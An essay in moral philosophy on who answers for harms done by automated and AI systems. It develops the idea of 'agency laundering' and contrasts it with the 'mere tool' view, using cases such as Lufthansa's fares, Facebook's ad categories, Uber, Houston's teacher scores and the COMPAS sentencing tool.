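# Agency laundering and the "mere tool" view: two ways of misattributing harm done by AI systems

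## Who can be answerable when an automated system causes harm

Companies, courts and governments now leave many decisions to software, and some of those decisions hurt people. There are two common and opposite mistakes about who should answer for the harm. Some people attribute the decision to the machine, which excuses the people behind it. Others treat the machine as a mere tool, which can put the blame on whoever was using it, even when the harm began with behaviour the machine had learned.

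A 2017 dispute about German air fares is a useful first case, partly because the software was so ordinary. Air Berlin, the country's second-largest airline, went bankrupt and stopped flying in late October. For a few months its larger rival Lufthansa had some domestic routes to itself, and passengers complained that fares had risen sharply. In November the Bundeskartellamt, the German competition authority, asked Lufthansa for information on its prices. According to Reuters' *Airlines shouldn't justify fare hikes with algorithms, German cartel chief says* (2017), the airline replied that it had not changed its pricing structures and that software chose automatically among up to 26 fares for each flight. A spokesman added, in The Daily Star's *Airlines can't blame computer models for higher fares*, that the bankruptcy had taken away 100 planes and 60,000 seats a day, so flights filled up sooner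 and late bookers found only the more expensive fares left.

Andreas Mundt, the head of the authority, told a newspaper that this was beside the point, since God in heaven had not written these algorithms. "Companies can't hide behind algorithms," he said, as quoted in English in The Local's *Watchdog accuses Lufthansa of price hikes in wake of Air Berlin bankruptcy* (2017).

Lufthansa and Mundt could both have been right. Lufthansa was explaining what had caused the higher fares, while Mundt was saying who had to answer for them. The booking system may have moved everyone into the expensive fares because seats were scarce, and Lufthansa could still owe its customers and the regulator an account of why it sold tickets that way.

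The investigation partly supported each side. The Bundeskartellamt's *Lufthansa tickets 25-30 per cent more expensive after Air Berlin insolvency* (2018) reports that fares for 56,064 tickets from the 13 busiest domestic routes had risen by 25 to 30 per cent on average over the previous year. But the loss of so many seats would have raised prices even in a healthy market, and fares returned to roughly their old level on the routes that the budget airline easyJet took over. The authority opened no abuse proceeding. It also found that "the software did it" was a poor description of events, because the airlines set the parameters for each flight separately, changed them as they went, and entered by hand any event that the system could not account for.

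So Lufthansa had to answer for the outcome, which is different from being guilty of it, and part of its answer was good. Mundt's famous sentence states a position rather than a ruling, and no one tested its principle in this case. In *Algorithms and Competition in a Digitalized World*, Mundt (2020) repeated that it should not matter whether an algorithm or an employee had adjusted the prices, but conceded that without formal proceedings the question of responsibility had made no difference to the result.

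### The drunken captain

Part of the trouble is that the word "responsible" is used for both questions. In *Punishment and Responsibility*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated this with a story about a sea captain. The captain was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew. On his last voyage he got drunk every night, and he was responsible for the loss of the ship with all aboard. There were rumours that he was insane, but the doctors considered him responsible for his actions. He maintained that the exceptional winter storms were responsible. The courts found him responsible for criminal negligence and for the loss of life and property, and he is morally responsible for the deaths.

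Hart distinguished four senses of "responsibility", as Karin Boxer explains in her chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*: role, causal, capacity and liability responsibility. *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, by Rubel, Castro and Pham, treats moral liability as the combination of the other three. The discussion below mainly uses those three.

Causal responsibility is the least demanding kind. Something is causally responsible for an outcome if it is a key part of the outcome's explanation. This doesn't require a mind, and storms, animals, faulty valves and booking systems can all be causally responsible. Boxer cites Hart's observation that when we say a living person *was* responsible for something, we usually mean that she caused it, but when we say she *is* responsible, we mean that she is liable for it now. It makes sense to say "The booking system was responsible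 for the fares", but "The booking system is responsible for the fares" sounds wrong unless we read it as a claim about causes.

Role responsibility is a duty to look ahead in some domain and prevent bad outcomes there. Hart had in mind offices such as the captain's, but he extended the idea to two friends on a mountain who agree that one will look after the food and the other the maps. Rubel and colleagues extend it further, to duties that everyone has as a moral agent, such as operating heavy machinery with care or bargaining in good faith. A captain's role responsibility includes anticipating bad weather and plotting a course accordingly, so even if the storms he blames were real, he can still be asked what he did about them. Lufthansa's appeal to its booking system is open to the same reply, because an airline that lets software set its fares can be asked what it expected the software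 to do when a competitor disappeared.

Capacity responsibility concerns whether a person was in a condition to be blamed at all. The usual requirements, which *Responsibility without consciousness* (Lacey, 2015) traces back at least to Aristotle, are that the person can grasp the considerations that bear on an action and can direct their own behaviour. A small child who causes an accident lacks these abilities, and an adult who has them may still lack the relevant facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion she had no reason to expect. We may well hesitate to blame her, even though she caused it.

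This last condition is the hardest to meet when a system is automated, because the person operating it often does not know why it does what it does. Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when nobody had enough knowledge or control to deserve the blame. Ignorance is not always an excuse, though. Rubel and colleagues note that even a captain whose drinking came from a clinical disorder might still bear some responsibility, because we can trace it back to things he did earlier. By the same reasoning, a manager who cannot explain a system's decision may still have to justify letting a system he could not explain make it.

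### Owing an account

If all three kinds of responsibility are present, the view that best fits the Lufthansa dispute is that the responsible person owes others her reasons. Angela Smith (2012) argues in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* that to be morally responsible for something is to be "open, in principle, to demands for justification regarding that thing". To blame someone is, at least implicitly, to demand that she justify herself.

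Smith gives her own height as an example of something she isn't answerable for, since it makes no sense to demand that she justify it. Someone who asks "Why are you so short?" can at most be seeking an explanation, such as her genes or childhood diet. The Lufthansa dispute depended on the ambiguity of such "why" questions. "Why did fares go up?" can be a request for an explanation or a demand for a justification, and the airline supplied an explanation. Its reply was informative, but it would have been complete only if Lufthansa were no more answerable for its fares than Smith is for her height.

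Marina Oshana, in *Ascriptions of Responsibility* (1997), reached a similar view. A person is responsible if and only if, in a line that Rubel and colleagues quote, "it ought to be the case that the person account for her behavior". The "ought" matters. Other people's anger does not make someone responsible, and neither does their failure to get angry let her off. She has to be someone from whom an account is due, and the account has to cover what she intended. This duty to explain one's reasons, intentions and actions to those entitled to ask is what "accountability" will mean from here on. (Smith prefers "answerability" for the general idea, and keeps "accountability" for cases in which somebody has violated an obligation to others.)

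On Smith's account, a person can be answerable for an oversight as well as for a plan, because what we fail to notice often reflects what we take to be important. A person can also be answerable without being guilty, since criticism is appropriate only if the conduct violates some moral norm.

David Shoemaker, whom Smith was writing against, thinks there is more to responsibility than this. He holds that some traits reflect on a person morally even though she can give no reasons for them. His example is a serial killer's mother who judges her son worthless but cannot stop caring about him. Shoemaker thinks it would be pointless to ask her to justify this, yet the caring is hers and shows something about who she is. Smith suspects that the mother does have reasons, rooted in her history with her son, but admits that she sees no way to settle the disagreement. Their dispute is about people,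 but a similar question arises for machines, since a model can also have traits that show something about it and that it cannot defend.

### Whether the machine itself could answer

Most writers hold that current AI systems can cause harm but cannot be to blame for it. They give different reasons, and some could be wrong even if others are right.

P. F. Strawson argued in 1962 that resentment, gratitude and similar attitudes belong to relationships in which people engage with each other as people. Rubel and colleagues apply this to Hart's ship. If an autopilot brought the ship safely through a storm, the passengers could be impressed, baffled or happy, but respect and admiration for the algorithm would be out of place, as would resentment if the ship hit the rocks.

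Language models produce text by drawing each next word from a range of probabilities learned from data, and they can generate fluent moral reasoning this way. In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that this reasoning does not guide the model's output, that the model has no commitments to stand by, and that drawing words by chance is not choosing them. If this is right, a model asked to justify itself would produce text that has the form of an account but no author.

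Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, start from institutions instead. They argue that holding someone to account works only if penalties affect them. Civil servants value their rank, their income and the limited years of their lives, so the law can influence them by threatening to take these away. It can't influence an AI system this way. In practice, this seems to me the strongest of the three arguments, because a regulator can accept it without first deciding what, if anything, goes on inside a model.

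The majority view has opponents. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes an accommodating camp, which holds that a system could in principle be a moral agent if its organisation were complex enough to support rationality, interaction and normative judgment. In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021) observed that philosophers and engineers had debated the matter for decades with little consensus.

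Those who think an AI system could in principle be answerable can also draw on an older theory of blame. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Moritz Schlick argued in 1930 that to ask who is responsible is to ask whose motives punishment and reward can usefully change. Developers already change a model's behaviour by rewarding some outputs in training and penalising others, so on a theory like Schlick's, machines differ less from people. The standard objection is that we blame wrongdoers for what they have done, and retraining a model after an accident does look more like repair than blame. Still, the claim that a system could in principle be answerable gives no one a reason to accept "the system decided" as a full answer today.

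### Developers, deployers, users and what a model has learned

If an AI system cannot answer for the harm it causes, some person or organisation has to, and there are usually several candidates. The developer builds the model, the deployer puts it into service, and the user gives it instructions. In the Lufthansa case, the deployer also set the parameters for each flight, so Mundt knew whom to question.

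It is often hard to identify who is answerable for harm done by an AI system. An AI agent is a program that passes a task to a language model and acts on the reply, often by calling on other software. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) divides such an agent into a coordinating program, a language model run by an outside provider, and a set of independent tools, and assigns causal responsibility each time one part hands the task to another. If a tool returns false results, for instance, the coordinating program is responsible for rejecting them. This helps locate the failure, but nobody can demand reasons from a program. The demand has to go to whoever decided what the program would accept, which may not be the company that trained the model or the one that wrote the tool.

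Trained models complicate the question further because some of their behavior comes from learned dispositions, which are tendencies acquired in training that nobody explicitly programmed. Suppose a software firm trains a model to rank job applicants, using a decade of hiring decisions in which managers seldom chose anyone with a gap in their work history. The model may well learn to rank such people low. The firm sells the model to a bank, where a recruiter asks it for the ten best candidates. No engineer wrote a rule about gaps, the recruiter did not ask for one, and possibly none of them knows about the tendency.

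The model's disposition helped cause the rejections, as the storms helped sink the ship, but that does not make the model blameworthy. We also cannot yet tell from this which people should answer for the rejections, since the firm chose the training data, the bank chose to rely on the rankings, and the recruiter acted on them.

### Two misattributions

The bank might tell a rejected applicant only that an objective system had assessed her. This might be agency laundering, in which someone obscures their responsibility for an outcome by involving a process, person or technology, so that others cannot get a proper account of what they did and why. The system did rank her low, but the bank's answer gives a false impression of who owes her an explanation.

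Alternatively, the software firm might say that its model is only a tool and that the recruiter made the decision. This is the mere-tool view, on which the people who made or used an AI system are both the explanation for whatever it does and responsible for it. Schmitz and Bryson point out that this view is attractive because we have well-established ways of thinking about tools, and these keep responsibility with human beings. But people who think of the model this way may look for the source of the harm only in the recruiter's instructions or the bank's supervision, and never examine what the model learned before either was involved.

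## How agency laundering works

Organisations blamed computers for their own decisions long before machine learning was common. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* that as institutions handed important work to software, there would be more and more harm that no one answered for. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, restates her argument and extends it to systems that learn from data.

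Nissenbaum took her account of blame from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who held that people are to blame for a harm when their faulty actions caused it. She thought computing made both the cause and the fault harder to establish, and listed four barriers to accountability. A large system has so many contributors that it may be hard to tell whose action caused the harm. Developers call their mistakes "bugs" and speak of them as natural hazards. Software companies keep the rights of owners while disclaiming liability. The last barrier is that people blame the computer.

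Blaming the computer is the barrier closest to agency laundering. Once we have found one explanation for an injury, Nissenbaum wrote, "the further role and responsibility of human agents tend to be underestimated." This can happen even when the explanation is correct. She compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting. The bullet plays an active part in the death, but it has no intentions, and somebody fired it.

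When people trace responsibility for a harm, they often stop at the computer, although nobody tracing responsibility for a shooting would be tempted to stop at the bullet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* suggests several reasons. The computer is often the last link in the chain before the harm, while the people who designed or chose it are far away. It also does work that a person used to do and answer for, so when a program replaces a loan officer, people can easily suppose that it has taken over her responsibility too. Finally, people attribute intentions to computers, especially when designers make a program interact with its users as a person would.

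There is some early evidence of this last tendency. Friedman and Millett (1995) interviewed 29 male computer science undergraduates, and 83 per cent of them attributed decision-making or intentions to computers. Only 21 per cent, about six students, consistently held computers morally responsible for errors. The sample is tiny and the study is more than thirty years old. Still, most of these students could think of a computer as making decisions without consistently blaming it for errors. That is enough for someone who wants to avoid questions, because her critics only have to stop asking about her, whether or not they blame the machine.

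### The five conditions

Nissenbaum described a way in which accountability breaks down. Rubel and colleagues tried to say when exploiting it is a distinct moral wrong. Their name for the wrong comes from money laundering, in which a criminal mixes illegal cash with the takings of a legitimate business so that all of it looks legal. They published their definition in 2019, and Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *The Responsibilities of Agents*, kept it unchanged. In plain words, someone launders her agency when five things are true:

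1. She is morally responsible for some area of decisions.
2. She brings in something else (a process, a person or an organisation) and makes it part of the cause of what happens there.
3. She credits it, openly or by implication, with qualities that matter morally, such as relevance, neutrality or reliability.
4. By doing this she obscures how far her own actions caused the outcome.
5. As a result, she fails to give an adequate account of events for which she is responsible.

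Their main example involves a committee rather than a computer. The chair of a department at the fictional Cheese State University has authority over the curriculum. She and several colleagues want to get rid of phlogiston studies (phlogiston is a substance chemists once thought escaped from burning things). Cutting the courses herself would infuriate the phlogiston scholars, so she hands the decision to a committee of people she knows want the subject gone. When the scholars complain, she tells them the committee made the decision.

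The chair meets all five conditions. The curriculum is her responsibility. The committee helps cause the change, because she has arranged for the courses to be cut only if it votes against them. By appointing it, she implies that it will weigh the evidence fairly and might reach a conclusion she doesn't expect, which she knows is false. This hides the fact that she arranged the result. When her colleagues ask why the courses were cut, she talks about the committee and leaves out what she was trying to do.

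The chair may have been right to cut the courses in phlogiston studies. Deceiving her colleagues about the process was still wrong, but Rubel et al. think there is a deeper problem. Her colleagues are entitled to ask for her reasons, and she has kept them from knowing there is anything to ask about. They would reasonably suppose that she had only delegated the decision. She could therefore launder her agency even if the curriculum were exactly the one a good chair would have made.

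Now suppose the chair wants phlogiston studies gone and knows the subject has so few supporters that any full committee will vote against it. She delegates the decision because she believes departments should govern themselves democratically. Rubel and colleagues call this case Democratic Chair and do not consider it laundering. Most of the conditions still hold. She is responsible for the curriculum, the committee helps cause the change, and she presents it as a fair body. The delegation may even obscure her part in getting the question onto the agenda. But the account she gives is true. She formed the committee because she thinks its members should decide, and in Rubel and colleagues' view, forming it is the only thing she has to account for.

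So the first four conditions can hold when nobody has done anything wrong, and only the failure to give an adequate account separates the sham from honest delegation. Both chairs want the same result, foresee it about equally well, and get it. To tell them apart, a colleague could ask, "Did you know how the committee would vote, and is that why you appointed it?" The democratic chair can truthfully answer yes to the first part and no to the second, while the other chair has to lie or admit to choosing the committee for its expected vote.

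The contrast is slightly less clear than Rubel and colleagues make it, though. If the democratic chair put the subject up for review because she dislikes it, her colleagues may fairly ask about that too, and appealing to self-government would not answer them. It seems better to say that she owes an explanation of both the review and the committee, and that she isn't laundering agency as long as she is ready to give both.

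### Facebook and Uber

In 2017 the news organisation ProPublica tested Facebook's automated system for selling advertisements. Its reporters found they could aim an advertisement at a category called "Jew hater", which had more than 2,200 members. The system flagged this audience as too small and suggested adding others, including "Second Amendment", the part of the US Constitution that protects gun ownership. Facebook approved the advertisement with minor changes.

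Facebook explained that algorithms had created the categories from what users typed into profile fields such as education, and promised to deal with the problem. Its chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, wrote that the company had "never intended or anticipated this functionality being used this way."

Rubel and colleagues consider this a clear case of laundering. Facebook controls the platform and already restricts some kinds of advertising, so the area is its responsibility. Its algorithms help to determine who sees which advertisement. By selling the categories with almost no human review, Facebook implied that they were relevant to advertisers and acceptable to everyone else. When ProPublica published its findings, the algorithms seemed the natural thing to investigate, rather than Facebook's reasons for building a system that saved it the cost of human reviewers. Sandberg's statement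 was no doubt true, but it did not tell the public why the company had let the system run with so little supervision.

The users who typed in the hateful phrases were to blame, as was any advertiser who paid to reach them, but their wrongdoing does not determine Facebook's own obligations. On Rubel and colleagues' view, it also matters little if the company was only careless. It would still have laundered whatever degree of responsibility it had, which depends on what it could reasonably have found out.

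Even so, "clear" seems too strong. Facebook disclosed how the categories had come about, and Sandberg's statement announced that the company had temporarily disabled some of its advertising tools, which amounted to admitting that it controlled them. Facebook's account was incomplete on the point that mattered most, but the company did not pretend, as the chair did, that someone else had been in charge.

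Two practices at the ride-hailing company Uber make a better test, because they look so similar. Uber uses its app to keep drivers on the road. The app may remind a driver that she is close to her target of $50 for the shift, or offer her the next passenger before she has dropped off the present one. Some drivers and other critics call these techniques manipulative. Rubel and colleagues do not think that they are laundering, because Uber does not hide what it is doing. A spokesperson told the New York Times that the company used them as incentives to drive. (They allow that the verdict might change if the app were so much like a game that drivers became addicted to it, since Uber would then be causing far more of the driving than it seemed to be.)

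The other practice concerns surge pricing. When passengers outnumber the available drivers, Uber raises fares, and drivers earn more. The app predicts when this will happen and prompts drivers to work then. Suppose it predicts that 100 people will want rides from Times Square at midnight on New Year's Eve, with only 60 drivers nearby. It notifies drivers that higher fares are likely, and 40 more set off. With their arrival, there is a driver for everyone by midnight, so Uber has no reason to raise fares, and the 40 who came for higher fares get ordinary ones. Drivers also do not know, when they accept a ride, whether the higher fare will apply.

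Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, said of surge pricing: "We are not setting the price. The market is setting the price." Rubel and colleagues object that the market did not send drivers the message or design the payment system. Uber decides what counts as a surge and uses the prospect of one to move drivers around the city. A driver who feels tricked deserves an explanation of that arrangement, and Kalanick's remark does not provide one.

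Both practices get people to drive more than they otherwise would, so someone who asked only whether Uber was manipulating its drivers might treat them alike. The definition separates them by what the driver can find out. When the app reminds her of her target, she can see who is urging her on. When the surge disappears, Uber has presented its own scheme as a fact about the world, and she may not realise there is anyone to complain to. The strength of the charge depends on what Uber tells such drivers, and Kalanick was speaking of surge pricing in general. If Uber stated plainly in the prompt that the extra money might vanish as other drivers responded, it would no longer be laundering its agency, even with the same software.

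### Houston's teachers and Loomis's sentence

Public bodies can also launder their agency, which arguably matters more because they act on the public's behalf. In 2012 the school district of Houston, Texas, set out to improve its teaching by firing its least effective teachers. It identified them with EVAAS, a product of the software company SAS that uses annual test results to estimate how much each teacher contributes to pupils' progress. In the first three years, according to Rubel and colleagues, the district "exited" between 20 and 25 per cent of the teachers it had rated ineffective.

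SAS kept its method secret, so teachers could not check their own scores, and the district had no procedure for finding clerical or coding errors. The district would not have corrected even a known error. Its FAQ explained that changing one teacher's information would mean paying to rerun the analysis for everyone, which might change all the other teachers' results. The teachers sued, arguing that the district had denied them due process, and Rubel and colleagues report that a federal court sided with them on this point in 2017.

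The district defended EVAAS by saying that it measured student progress reliably. Even if it did, that would not justify firing anyone, since students' progress depends on many things besides their teacher. The American Statistical Association had pointed out in 2014 that most studies find teachers have only a marginal effect on the test scores that such models use, and added that the resulting rankings of teachers were unstable "even under the best conditions". Rubel and colleagues argue that by repeatedly mentioning one thing the software did well, the district obscured its own decision to fire people over results largely outside their control. The district told these teachers that it fired them for being ineffective, but the scores could not establish that they were.

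If Houston's administrators sincerely believed in the scores, the charge of laundering is weaker, because they told the teachers their real reason for firing them, even though it was a bad one, whereas the chair concealed her purpose. The charge is more convincing when it rests on the uncorrected errors. The district plainly owed an answer to a teacher who said her score was mistaken. But it had chosen a system that left it unable to answer her, and then cited the cost of answering as a reason not to try.

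Rubel and colleagues cite the case of Eric Loomis to show how an institution can use such a score and stay answerable. Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to crimes related to a drive-by shooting. Before sentencing him, the trial court received a report that included his results from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to offend again, based on criminal record, family, friends, work, housing and many other factors. COMPAS classified Loomis as high risk for offending in general and for violence. The judge mentioned this in court and gave him a sentence in the maximum range, although Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, had made clear that it was not designed for sentencing.

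The judge also cited Loomis's admitted conduct and his behavior under earlier supervision, and indicated that these led to a similar conclusion. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence because "other independent factors" supported it and the score had not been decisive. It also ruled that courts may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone, or for how long, and that any report containing a score must carry warnings about the score's weaknesses.

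Rubel and colleagues conclude that the ruling prevents trial courts from using an algorithm to distance themselves from their decisions. This seems right as a description of the rule, but the ruling came after Loomis's sentence, so it could not have kept the trial judge answerable. He was answerable because he had stated reasons that Loomis could challenge on appeal. Rubel and colleagues note that if he had written only that he agreed with the COMPAS assessment, he would have laundered his agency even if the sentence was the right one.

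Rubel and colleagues raise, but do not pursue, the further worry that the judge might have been persuaded by the score and found his other reasons afterwards, perhaps without noticing. He would then have been taking credit for a judgment that came partly from the program, which is the reverse of what the chair did. An appeal court can require a judge to give reasons and make sure that somebody has to defend them, but it has no way of checking whether those reasons led to his decision.

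### Laundering with the language of tools

Nobody in these cases had to claim that the software was an agent. Houston described EVAAS as a reliable measure, and Kalanick did not mention software at all, only a market. The third condition requires that someone credit the system with morally relevant qualities, and neutrality and reliability are qualities we look for in instruments. We do not ask a nurse to justify a thermometer's reading. Describing a scoring system as a measuring device invites us to treat its scores in the same way, as facts that nobody chose.

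A company can therefore insist that its system is only a tool and launder its agency at the same time. The bank with the "objective" hiring system could admit that people are in charge of the system, and the rejected applicant might still conclude that those people had nothing to explain about her own case.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the belief that technology is ethically neutral as a barrier to responsibility separate from blaming the computer. People who hold this belief overlook that somebody chose to use a computer for the task and chose the system. The technology itself is also often not neutral. *Responsibility and Automated Decision Making* (2023), on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association, points out that vendors sometimes sell automated systems as a cure for human bias when the systems have learned from biased human decisions.

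Machine learning has made some more sophisticated appeals to neutrality possible. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system that detects tumours with 94 per cent accuracy, both in testing and in use. If it reads 10,000 scans, it will get about 600 wrong. A patient whose tumour it missed asks what happened, and the engineers tell her that the system is performing exactly as expected. They are right about its overall accuracy, but they haven't explained what happened with her scan. They have also presented the error rate as a fixed property of the system, even though somebody decided that 94 per cent was good enough to put it into use.

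If people don't accept the overall error rate as an explanation for a mistake, the engineers can call the mistake a bug, and if people don't accept that either, the engineers can return to the error rate. They can also blame randomness. Engineers usually shuffle the examples on which they train a model, and Cooper and colleagues cite research in which changing only the order made a tumour detector perform surprisingly differently. If the detector then misses a tumour, the engineers can attribute this to chance, even though they chose a training method with this feature and chose which of the resulting models to release.

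Cooper and colleagues also give a real example, again involving COMPAS. After ProPublica reported in 2016 that the program's scores were biased, Northpointe replied that different mathematical definitions of fairness are incompatible, and it pointed to a definition under which no bias appeared. Such an appeal to mathematics can be correct but incomplete, because if a program cannot be fair in every sense, someone has to choose which sense to use, and defendants can ask who chose and why.

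### Related ideas

Several other terms overlap with agency laundering. One is "bias laundering", which comes from a remark by the software developer Maciej Cegłowski at a 2016 conference: "Machine learning is like money laundering for bias." If the police have patrolled Black neighbourhoods too heavily, a program that learns from their records will send them back there, and its calculations will look impartial. Bias laundering conceals prejudice, and Rubel and colleagues regard it as one variety of agency laundering, which can conceal many other things as well.

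Masking, a term from the legal scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, is the deliberate use of data mining to discriminate while hiding the intention to do so. An employer who picks a scoring formula because it will exclude women is masking. Agency laundering need not involve an intention to discriminate, since neither the chair nor Uber was discriminating against anyone.

People use "moral outsourcing" more loosely, usually for handing a moral choice to a machine and then speaking as if the machine had made it. This does treat the system as an agent. "Value laundering" is an equally loose term, generally used for passing off a contestable value judgement as a technical result. Northpointe's reply would be an example if the company had treated its preferred definition of fairness as the only mathematically possible one.

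### Objections

In 2019 Rubel and colleagues rejected the suspicion that "laundering" is just a colourful metaphor for ordinary dishonesty. They wrote that agency laundering was "a concept and a name, not merely a metaphor", and no more figurative than money laundering. By 2021 they had conceded that money laundering is a metaphor too, and they defended the term as a way to give people the gist before they follow the whole argument. This concession makes little difference to their account, because its five conditions do not depend on the comparison with money laundering.

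The conditions appear to cover cases that the word "deception" does not. The chair deceived her colleagues, but Houston's claim about measuring progress may have been accurate, and Facebook's description of how its categories arose was accurate. In each case, people who were entitled to a justification got something else, which can happen without anyone lying.

Rubel and colleagues leave open whether agency laundering must be intentional. They think that their definition allows for inadvertent laundering, but they are unsure how much it would matter morally. Their example of the two chairs seems to suggest that intent is required, since the first chair set up a sham committee to avoid questions. But the definition requires an inadequate account, not a plan to evade. An account can be inadequate because the speaker is lying, has never thought about her own part, or trusts the vendor's brochure.

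Intent affects how much blame someone deserves for agency laundering. An organisation that sets up a system expressly to avoid being held to account, which Rubel and colleagues call preemptive laundering, deserves far more blame than a junior official who honestly believes that "the computer worked it out" is an explanation. But the two replies are equally useless to the person asking, which is a good reason not to make intent part of the definition. We can also often tell whether an organisation has answered the question, but we rarely know what it intended.

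Three of the four cases involve an organisation, and some philosophers doubt that a company or a school district can be morally responsible for anything. Rubel and colleagues reply that we resent companies and speak of their reasons, so it is plausible that a company can owe an account of its actions. They add that if a company's responsibility is really just that of its members, then its members have laundered their agency.

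The second reply doesn't adequately address harms that result from several people's work. Suppose one team at an advertising company built the categories, another wrote the software that suggests them, and a manager in a third department cut the budget for human review. Each could give a full and honest account of what they did, but none could explain why the company was selling access to anti-Semites. If responsibility belongs only to individuals, no one here may have laundered anything, yet the public still has no answer. This is again Nissenbaum's problem of many contributors. The first reply handles it better, because a company can owe an explanation that no single employee can give, and it can assign someone to put one together.

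The most serious objection to the definition is that it may cover too much. Nearly all delegation meets the first three conditions. For example, a hospital is responsible for its diagnoses, sends blood samples to an outside laboratory, and assures patients that the laboratory is reliable. Patients may well be unaware of how much the choice of laboratory affected their results. None of this is wrong, and modern institutions could not work without this kind of delegation.

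Rubel and colleagues would say that the hospital is like the democratic chair. It owes an explanation for using the laboratory, and it can give one. They describe a similar case in which a public agency adopts a program like COMPAS because its staff have been assessing defendants arbitrarily, and openly acknowledges that the program has its own biases. The agency has to justify adopting the program, but it has not hidden that decision. The hospital would start to launder its agency if a patient asked why it had trusted a laboratory with a history of errors and it told her only that the laboratory was reliable.

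So ordinary delegation does not count as agency laundering under this definition, but applying the definition depends on what counts as "adequate", and Rubel and colleagues give no general standard for that. How much someone has to explain presumably varies with what is at stake and who is asking. Two people could agree on every fact about Houston's teacher scores and still disagree about whether the district had laundered its agency, because they had different views of what it owed the teachers.

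The definition can also apply beyond software and committees. In 2019 Rubel and colleagues considered whether David Cameron, then British prime minister, had laundered his agency through the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, which he had called to ease tensions within his party. Afterwards he said that he regretted losing, but that he had promised the vote before the 2015 election, his party's manifesto had included it and Parliament had legislated for it. These points all concerned the process. Rubel and colleagues left readers to decide whether he had adequately accounted for his own part.

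## When people say that the system acted on its own

Houston's school district treated its software as a measuring device, and Uber's chief executive attributed fares to the market. Both made a decision look like a fact nobody had chosen. An organisation can also avoid questions by describing its software in nearly the opposite way, as something that learns, adapts and surprises the people who built it. Air Canada in effect told a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. More often, a company says only that it could not have predicted what its system did.

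This excuse is harder to dismiss than the appeal to neutrality because it is sometimes true and a serious philosophical argument supports it.

### A machine that nobody controls

Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines would cause harm for which we could not fairly hold anyone responsible. He reasoned that people are responsible for an outcome only if they have control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts, being free to decide, and having suitable alternatives.

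With an ordinary machine, the operating manual determines who has control. It lists what the machine will do, so an operator who follows it can predict the results and accepts responsibility for them. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. If someone uses a candle properly and still burns down his house, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, we blame the manufacturer, because candles aren't supposed to explode.

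Matthias thinks that learning machines upset this arrangement. His argument has five steps:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it.
2. A learning machine can change its own rules while it is in use, in response to surroundings that its maker never saw.
3. So neither the maker nor the operator can predict what it will do in a particular situation.
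4. So "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to be responsible for them.
5. When such a machine does harm, there is therefore a responsibility gap.

One of Matthias's examples is based on AIBO, a robot dog that Sony began selling in 1999. AIBO could learn words and, in experiments, new ways of walking. Matthias imagines an advanced version that keeps adjusting its walk. It learns that galloping uses less battery power, gallops around the apartment, and injures a small child. The manufacturer did not program it to gallop, and the parents only switched it on.

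The loss of control comes in degrees. A programmer who writes every line of a conventional program can inspect and correct it, so she is responsible for its errors. A neural network stores what it has learned across a large table of numbers that nobody can read, and the only way to find out what it will do is to test it. Some systems also learn by trial and error while they work. Their designers have to permit mistakes, since a system that never tried anything new would never improve.

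Matthias illustrates this with a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will fall to a minimum, but Matthias points out that a statistic doesn't show who is responsible for this particular wait. The engineers with the 94 per cent accurate tumour detector also gave their patient a statistic. Cooper and colleagues concluded that the engineers owed her a better answer, but Matthias thinks there may be nobody who could give one.

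He does not think we can avoid the problem by giving up such machines, because simpler ones could not explore planets or diagnose cancer where there is no pathologist. We also cannot always put a person in charge of such machines, since some work too fast to supervise and others have more information than their operators do.

The weakest step is the move from prediction to control. Nobody at the toy company could have predicted that this robot would hit this child on this afternoon, but the company could have known that a heavy, fast robot with an unsettled walk may run into children. Matthias almost grants this in a footnote about the lift, where he says that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising their dangers. He calls that "a different point", though it would surely be the main one for the injured child's parents.

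The second step also fits today's chatbots badly. A company normally trains a language model and then freezes its learned numbers before releasing it, so it can test the same model that its customers will use. The text that the model receives still varies, including instructions, web pages and other people's posts, and no one can test every combination. The model's behavior is therefore still unpredictable, but less so than that of a machine that keeps learning after it is sold.

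Matthias does not seem to regard the gap as an excuse for companies. In an interview with The Irish Times (2023), he said that closing it means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people who can afford to ignore the rules.

### Tracing the harm back to a choice

The obvious reply is that somebody built and sold the toy. Rubel and colleagues retell the story with a manufacturer that never fully tested whether its robot could knock over a toddler. Matthias looks only at the collision, but they also consider the development, marketing and sale of the toy, all of which the manufacturer controlled. By selling the toy for use around children, the manufacturer implied that it was safe for them.

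On their account, this manufacturer has been careless but has not yet laundered its agency, because it has not hidden its part in the injury. It would launder its agency if it announced that it could not have anticipated the injury because machine learning is opaque. So a company can launder its agency simply by claiming a responsibility gap exists.

This is a good reply to the careless manufacturer, but it depends on the carelessness, which Rubel and colleagues added to the story. Suppose the company had run the robot for a year in furnished apartments, limited its speed, padded its body and warned parents about the remaining risks. If a child were still injured in a way nobody had imagined, we could trace the injury back to the decision to sell the robot, but that decision would have been reasonable, and the company could truthfully say that it could not have anticipated the injury. Rubel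 and colleagues leave open whether there are real responsibility gaps, so their argument shows that claiming one can be a trick, but not how to tell when it is.

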